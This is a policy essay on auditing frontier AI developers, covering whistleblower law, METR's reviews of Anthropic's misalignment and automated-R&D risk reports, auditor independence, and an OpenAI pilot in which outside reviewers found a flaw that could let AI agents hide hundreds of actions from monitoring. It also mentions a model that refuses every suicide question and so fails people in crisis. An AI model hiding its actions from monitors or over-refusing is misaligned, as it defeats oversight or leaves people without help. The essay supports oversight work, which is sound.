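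Securities law protects investors, so a false safety report that never affects the share price may bring the developer no penalty, however dangerous the model. A private company also has fewer shareholders who might sue. A developer could still lose customers or government contracts if the falsehood came out, but that depends on how much buyers care and whether a rival sells something as good.

A developer incurs these losses only if someone exposes the false report, and often that would have to be an employee. If 50 people know that a report is false, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of revealing it, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one will. At half a percent each, the chance is 22 percent. SB 53 is meant to raise these odds by banning retaliation. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), developers must also give staff who work on critical risks a notice of their rights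 and have them acknowledge it every year.

However, the law offers whistleblowers no reward. Regulatory Oversight (2025) explains that they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, whereas MORSECORP's head of security received $851,000 under the False Claims Act. The law caps penalties at $1 million, so even a quarter of the largest penalty would be $250,000, which may be less than an employee's unsold shares in the company are worth. Legislators also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, which could exclude some of the outside testers who see the evidence.

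Zvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and warned publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Robinson called for a change of culture as well as new rules. His warning may matter to customers and legislators, but carelessness is much harder to prosecute than a forged record.

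### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has done some of the closest outside checking of a developer's self-assessment so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised the rating from the "very low" given in its previous report.

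METR had no access to Anthropic's models or staff for this review. It read only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and described its own work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. That makes the low rating temporary, because each more capable model weakens the main reason for it.

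METR found the argument for the rating much less convincing than the rating. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. A developer can therefore reach a correct rating by a method that would have missed a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the published one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, since a description of what a monitor misses can help someone evade it. But a careful outsider who read only the published version would have rated the monitoring too highly, even if every sentence in it was true, just as a customer would overrate a supplier's backups after seeing only the logs of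 successful restores.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public report, which suggests that outside review can improve a report as well as assess it.

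### How access and redactions affected the findings

METR had much better access for a second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had placed them in too low a capability tier, an error that benefits the developer. Five days after the review, the company told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, partly because of what it expected from future models.

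This time Anthropic did redact material, which limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Chan and Huamani. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR acknowledging that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

METR also took part in a pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could study OpenAI's code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

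| | Anthropic, October review | Anthropic, November review | OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | The internal risk report | The internal report, company data and staff interviews | Code, documents and some technical staff |
| Time spent with the company's data or systems | None | About 11 weeks | Three weeks |
| What the company could remove | Anything, including the whole review | Any non-public information | Sensitive information |
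| What readers could learn about redactions | There were none | Whether they affected important findings | Nothing |

The reviewers at OpenAI found a flaw in the monitoring that they would probably have missed by reading a report from the company, because a company cannot describe a flaw it doesn't know about. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public learned less from this pilot than from the others because the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

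The disclosure rule in the November review is a simple improvement. Readers could not see what Anthropic had removed, but METR could tell them whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. METR made a similar statement in an earlier pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

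### Levels of assurance

An audit based only on the developer's documents deserves less trust than one that tests the developer's systems, but either might conclude, "We agree that the risk is low." In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

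Auditors at the third and fourth levels would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, and those at the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so no audit available today can rule out that a determined developer has deceived its auditors about something important.

METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's account. Its November review moved towards the second level by using internal data and interviews, but it covered only AI's effect on the pace of research. A developer could pass that review and still protect its models badly against theft, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine security, internal use and decision-making together.

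The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The annual audits Illinois will require could be out of date within weeks if a developer releases a new model. The paper suggests combining periodic examinations, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

The paper lists 27 organisations for its contributors, including METR, SaferAI and others that carry out assessments or could sell them if audits became compulsory. These assessors and potential assessors have the most relevant experience, but they also stand to gain from the paper's recommendation.

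In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies the power to check it. They see the law as a way to collect evidence that regulators can learn from before deciding what to demand, and conclude that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and better information about serious incidents. In the meantime, developers may supply mostly favourable evidence, and the $1 million cap on penalties does little to deter them.

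### Who would choose and pay the auditors

Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic chose Accenture itself and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. The Gujarat experiment showed the risk of letting an audited company choose and pay its auditor, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be worth more than the audit.

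A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. This rule would exclude many large consulting firms, which have the staff for a long audit but also sell or use the developers' products.

METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations and accepting no fee, but it still needs access, which a developer can refuse next time. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

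METR's record addresses part of this. In October it severely criticised Anthropic's evidence, when the company could still have vetoed the review. This shows that METR was willing to publish bad news and that Anthropic was willing to allow it. It doesn't show what would have happened if METR had rated the risk as high just before a major release or share sale. Gyges's point about authority would still apply even if METR were perfectly independent.

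Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing their companies to independent external auditors, but the companies still have considerable control over what those auditors see and publish. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled.

Developers could instead use a system based on the Gujarat reform, in which they pay into a common fund and a public body assigns the auditors and sets the fee. If each developer paid $10 million a year, Anthropic's share would equal about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

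Someone would then need to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US-listed companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Anyone re-checking an audit also needs the evidence the first auditor saw. SB 1047 would have preserved it by requiring developers to keep the unredacted audit for as long as the model was available plus five years.

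### Which safeguards suit a handful of developers

The threat of a ban works best on assessors with many clients to lose. In the earlier example, re-checking 2 percent of certificates was enough to stop an assessor with 100 clients from doing a favour for one of them. An AI auditor might have only four clients. If each pays the same fee, the chance of a re-check has to be at least 25 percent before keeping one client's fee is no longer worth the risk of losing all four.

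With so few audits, though, a supervisor could re-check every one. Carrying out a threat to ban inaccurate auditors would be harder. If only three firms can do the work, banning one for a year removes a third of the capacity, and developers might then have grounds to ask for a delay. Cutting an inaccurate auditor's pay, as the researchers in Gujarat did, or publishing its errors would be a more credible threat.

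The shortage is already visible. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell compared the six METR researchers due to work inside Anthropic with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expected the six to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Another commenter, John Strand, called the arrangement exactly the oversight that people had been asking for. Six people can do useful work by testing a few claims thoroughly, but they can't certify a whole company.

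Independence rules will make the shortage of auditors worse at first. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. If auditors had to wait a year before joining a developer, companies could not reward a lenient review with a quick job offer, but fewer experts might agree to become auditors.

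There are so few AI developers that auditing a random sample of them makes little sense. Auditors can instead sample within each company by choosing which tests to repeat, which days of monitoring logs to read and which employees to interview. They can also adapt the audit items that school-testing researchers use to detect coaching. For example, if an auditor secretly plants 50 examples of misconduct among an AI agent's actions and the developer's monitoring catches 45, the estimated detection rate is 90 percent, with a plausible range of 78 to 97 percent. This estimate is more informative than a page describing the monitoring system, provided the planted examples resemble what a real agent would do.

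Few outside records cover unreleased models, so auditors will have to rely on records the company keeps for its own purposes, such as the complete history of its test runs. With that history, they could check whether the developer ran only the test it reported or ran ten and reported the most reassuring result.

Developers can allow outside audits and still protect confidential information. At OpenAI, visiting researchers used company computers that never left the building. A developer can reasonably stop an auditor from publishing instructions for evading a safeguard, but it has no comparable reason to hide the auditor's overall grade or to conceal that it removed something important from the auditor's report.

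A harder problem is that the tests themselves are unsettled. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended, or reordering the answers, can change the result. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well for safety while failing to direct a person in crisis to help. If an auditor repeats the developer's test, a matching score may mean only that both used the same bad test.

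Auditors should choose some of the tests themselves and write down beforehand what result would change the grade. They would still make mistakes, so a heavy fixed fine for every disagreement between auditor and developer would punish developers for the weaknesses of the science. A law could instead reserve its largest penalties for invented or deliberately withheld results and set them as a share of revenue. A developer that promptly reports its own eleven-month gap could then pay little or nothing, but if it hid the gap, it could lose more than it gained.
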